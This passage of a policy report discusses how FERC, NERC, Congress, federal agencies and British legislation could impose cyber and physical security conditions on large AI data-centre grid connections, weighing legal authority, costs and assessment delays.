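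The proposal would be a large improvement. Its nine controls make an intrusion less likely, but they do not limit how fast demand could change if one succeeded. They also omit offline backups and restoration tests, which NERC's voluntary guideline covers. Regulators could add these, along with a battery or other device that limits sudden changes in demand regardless of the scheduler's commands.

The proposal also wouldn't protect the utility's substation next door, and it does little about existing sites. PJM's ride-through proposal shows that a regional rule can cover them too.

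### What FERC took up

On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large customers, but the orders did not themselves change any rules. In its order to PJM, FERC suggested defining a large load as a new customer of at least 50 MW at one site, connected at more than 69 kV and not sharing its connection with a generator.

FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, argued that separate orders would be quicker than a national rule. She pointed to an earlier rule on connecting generators, which FERC first outlined in July 2021 and grid operators had still not fully implemented in June 2026. But the law firm Bracewell (2026) warned that separate orders may leave the regions with different requirements. The six regions also contain only about two-thirds of the demand subject to FERC's rates. Swett did not rule out a national rule later.

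| Request in the proposal | FERC's response by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Faster service for sites that can cut demand | Asked grid operators to justify not offering it, or to propose it |
| Standard studies and agreements | Suggested studies lasting 60 to 90 days and standard contract terms, but region by region |
| Security conditions for faster service | Not among the operating requirements FERC listed in June |
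| Outside attestation before power | Not among them either |
| An order to NERC to file standards for computational loads by the end of 2026 | Issued on 16 July |
| Cybersecurity and physical security in that order | Left out |

FERC adopted much of the framework but not its security conditions. The July order is still worded broadly enough for NERC to add them. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) refers to "reliability risks" from connecting computational loads, and the legal definition of reliable operation includes withstanding a cyberattack. NERC could put security into its March 2027 work plan without waiting for another order.

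In June, FERC expressed concern that PJM's rules don't require large customers to let PJM disconnect them remotely in an emergency. Adding that requirement, as FERC suggested, would make security more urgent, because an intruder who forged the disconnect command could remove 1,000 MW at once on the example campus. Customers who want the new flexible services would also need controls that hold their demand to an agreed level. The sites with faster service could therefore be the ones whose demand is easiest to change remotely, which is a good reason to make security a condition of that service.

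Grid operators could ask FERC to pause the proceedings for up to 90 days while they prepared new rules. They filed on 16 November, about when a full pause would have ended. As Howland reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026), PJM proposed studying large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review. Other grid operators focused on flexible demand, customers that bring their own generating capacity, and cost transparency.

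PJM's year-long review would take much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC suggested, although it would also cover new power plants. The June order gives outsiders 30 days to respond to such filings, so the deadline would be about 16 December. Some filings may have shorter deadlines, so anyone who wants security conditions added should check each one immediately.

FERC could also act by itself. Commissioner David LaCerte warned in June that FERC would dictate the solutions if grid operators did not fix the problems. He called this "a statement of duty" and not a threat (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, 2026). But FERC would first have to find the existing rules unreasonable, and the June order did not list missing security conditions as a reason.

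### What the others involved wanted

NERC wanted to work in phases. It told FERC in November 2025 that the situation required "quick and decisive action", and in March 2026 it promised its first standards by the end of the year. Climate Solutions Law (2026) explains that NERC chose a "bridge standard" to deal with the most pressing problems without reopening many existing standards at once. The approach let NERC file early but left difficult subjects until later.

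ERCOT advised NERC to develop infrastructure-protection rules for computational loads in the second phase. IFP reports that no other commenter on NERC's plan raised the subject directly. NERC's drafting team did not add security to the first phase or set a date for it in the second. ERCOT's advice was reasonable if the second phase covers security, but deferring security rules without a date leaves companies with nothing to prepare for.

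In the comments that FERC cites, utilities and data-centre companies said more about speed and money than about security. Microsoft raised disputes over study times and delays, and the developer Vantage complained that studies lacked transparency. The utility group Exelon warned that other customers might have to pay for grid upgrades if a planned data centre never opened. These comments suggest that data-centre companies value faster connection enough to accept stronger security requirements in return. They don't show that the companies would accept outside inspections, and large customers in Texas resisted binding ride-through rules.

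### Objections and replies

State regulators already object to FERC setting terms for connecting retail customers and could object to security conditions for the same reason. In October 2026, FERC itself rejected most of a PJM plan to cut off large customers that lacked matching new generation, partly because the plan intruded on state authority (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) quotes analysts who thought FERC's more cautious June orders would protect it from lawsuits for now.

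The Institute for Progress relies on a precedent from 2003, when FERC standardised the connection of generators larger than 20 MW because connection is part of transmission service. The comparison is imperfect because generators sell wholesale power, which FERC regulates, while data centres mostly buy at retail. A narrower, safer argument is that if PJM can require equipment that lets it disconnect the campus, it can reasonably require that nobody else be able to operate that equipment. FERC would find it harder to justify a rule on guards inside the server halls, because they have little to do with transmission.

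Cost is a weak objection to binding requirements for a gigawatt campus. If the nine controls cost $50 million, they would add less than 0.2% to the $30 billion assumed earlier for the servers. A 50 MW site with $1.5 billion of servers might have to spend $20 million, or 1.3%, because some costs are the same for smaller sites. A rule could apply the basic controls to every large site and require full outside assessment only where one system can change load by several hundred megawatts.

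Delay is a more serious problem, because the proposal offers speed and assessments could create another queue. If PJM gains 30 GW of new data centres by 2030, averaging 300 MW each, assessors would have to examine 100 sites, or about 25 a year. If each assessment took five people eight weeks, the whole PJM region would need about 22 full-time assessors, plus more for repeat visits. That is manageable if training starts early. Holding up the finished campus for a week would waste about $115 million of server time, so assessment should begin during construction.

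If the assessor is late through no fault of the company, the agreement could let the first building open at reduced power with its remote controls disconnected. The utility would still have a reason to insist on the full assessment before supplying the other nine buildings.

Companies might object that the requirements duplicate the CIP standards, which already cover grid computers, and the security audits that many cloud companies already pay for. IFP replies by citing NERC's finding about how much equipment the stricter CIP categories leave out. An ordinary cloud audit may also never examine a relay or UPS controller. Duplication would begin when NERC's permanent standards took effect, so the agreement should say that each interim condition ends once an equivalent standard becomes enforceable, and regulators should accept one assessment for both.

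A list of every grid-facing system and its flaws would be very useful to an attacker. The assessor can read the details at the site and give the utility only a signed result, the date, the systems examined, how many megawatts each can change, and any serious failures. The utility doesn't need network addresses or camera locations. Federal law exempts designated information about critical electric infrastructure from public-records requests, but thieves could still steal files from a utility or assessor, so the best protection is to keep fewer copies.

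In June, FERC suggested that PJM publish a searchable list of the grid upgrades needed for each large customer, including the type of equipment and estimated cost. State regulators need this information to decide who should pay, but a saboteur could use it to find substations that serve a single data centre. FERC also asked PJM to consider ways to protect confidential data. PJM could publish the cost and general area of each upgrade and give the exact location only to regulators.

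### Federal land and federal customers

The government has more freedom when it owns the land or buys the service, because it can set terms without proving that the wider grid is at risk. President Biden's Executive Order 14141, of 14 January 2025, told the Departments of Defense and Energy to lease sites for large AI data centres. Companies leasing the sites would have had to follow federal guidelines on cyber, supply-chain and physical security. President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 and issued another that focused on faster permits.

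The Trump administration still sought strong security for government work. Its AI Action Plan, published the same day, called for technical standards for high-security data centres used by the military and intelligence agencies. These sites were meant to resist the most capable state attackers, a much higher standard than a commercial site could reasonably meet. The plan also called for keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of the energy and telecommunications systems that support AI. The next day, the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River.

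The revoked order shows the weakness of this route, since the policy lasted about half a year. Terms in a signed lease are harder to undo, so an agency should put the security duties in the lease rather than refer to a policy that may change. The agency could also use the lease to require things that section 215 can't, such as a second supply route, spare transformers or two weeks of backup power for essential systems. If the government owns the surrounding land, it can also reserve a path for the second line.

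A federal customer has less influence than a landlord. An agency that rents 20 MW of the example campus could insist on separate servers and backup power, but it might struggle to get changes made to the substation that supplies the other 980 MW. Several agencies would have a better chance of getting those changes if they used the same contract terms.

### What Congress could add

In the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2026, Congress directed the Pentagon to develop cyber and physical security requirements for the AI systems it buys and to apply them to contractors. These requirements could influence the wider industry, because a company may prefer to build all its sites the same way. However, they apply only to defence suppliers and do not create a general duty to protect power supplies.

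Two Senate bills introduced in early 2026 would encourage off-grid sites, which the grid's security rules mostly do not cover. Tom Cotton's DATA Act would exempt certain off-grid power systems from federal electricity regulation. The GRID Act, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make large data centres use their own power supplies to protect households from higher electricity bills. The sponsors of either bill could add security requirements for off-grid sites whose failure would endanger the public.

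Only a new statute could remove the limits of section 215 nationwide. Congress could let FERC protect the supply to a data centre that provides essential services, even if its loss would leave the rest of the grid stable. Congress could also decide who pays and require companies to report intrusions directly to grid operators. But legislation is slow even after a disaster. The first mandatory standards under section 215 took effect in June 2007, almost four years after the 2003 blackout.

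### The British approach

The British government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. As introduced, it would regulate data centres with a capacity of at least 1 MW, or 10 MW if a company runs the site only for its own use. It would also regulate "large load controllers", companies that can remotely control at least 300 MW of demand through smart appliances such as car chargers and heating systems. Both groups would have to manage their security risks and report serious incidents, with a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. The maximum penalty would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Parliament can amend these terms.

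The rule for load controllers depends on how much demand a company can change, regardless of who owns the equipment, whereas NERC's proposed threshold depends on the size of each site. For example, an American software company that manages power at forty data centres of 40 MW each could change 1,600 MW of demand, more than the example campus. Every site would fall below NERC's 50 MW threshold, but a rule based on total controllable demand would cover the company.

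The British category concerns smart appliances, so it would solve only part of the problem for AI sites. A company that schedules computing across its own data centres would probably come under the bill's data-centre rules instead. Those rules aim to keep the data centre's service running as well as secure, so the regulator could ask about backup power and supply routes even if losing the site would not bring down the wider grid.

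CIP-002 already uses a 300 MW threshold for utility systems that disconnect customers, so American regulators could apply the same threshold to a data centre's load-management software without waiting for a new law.
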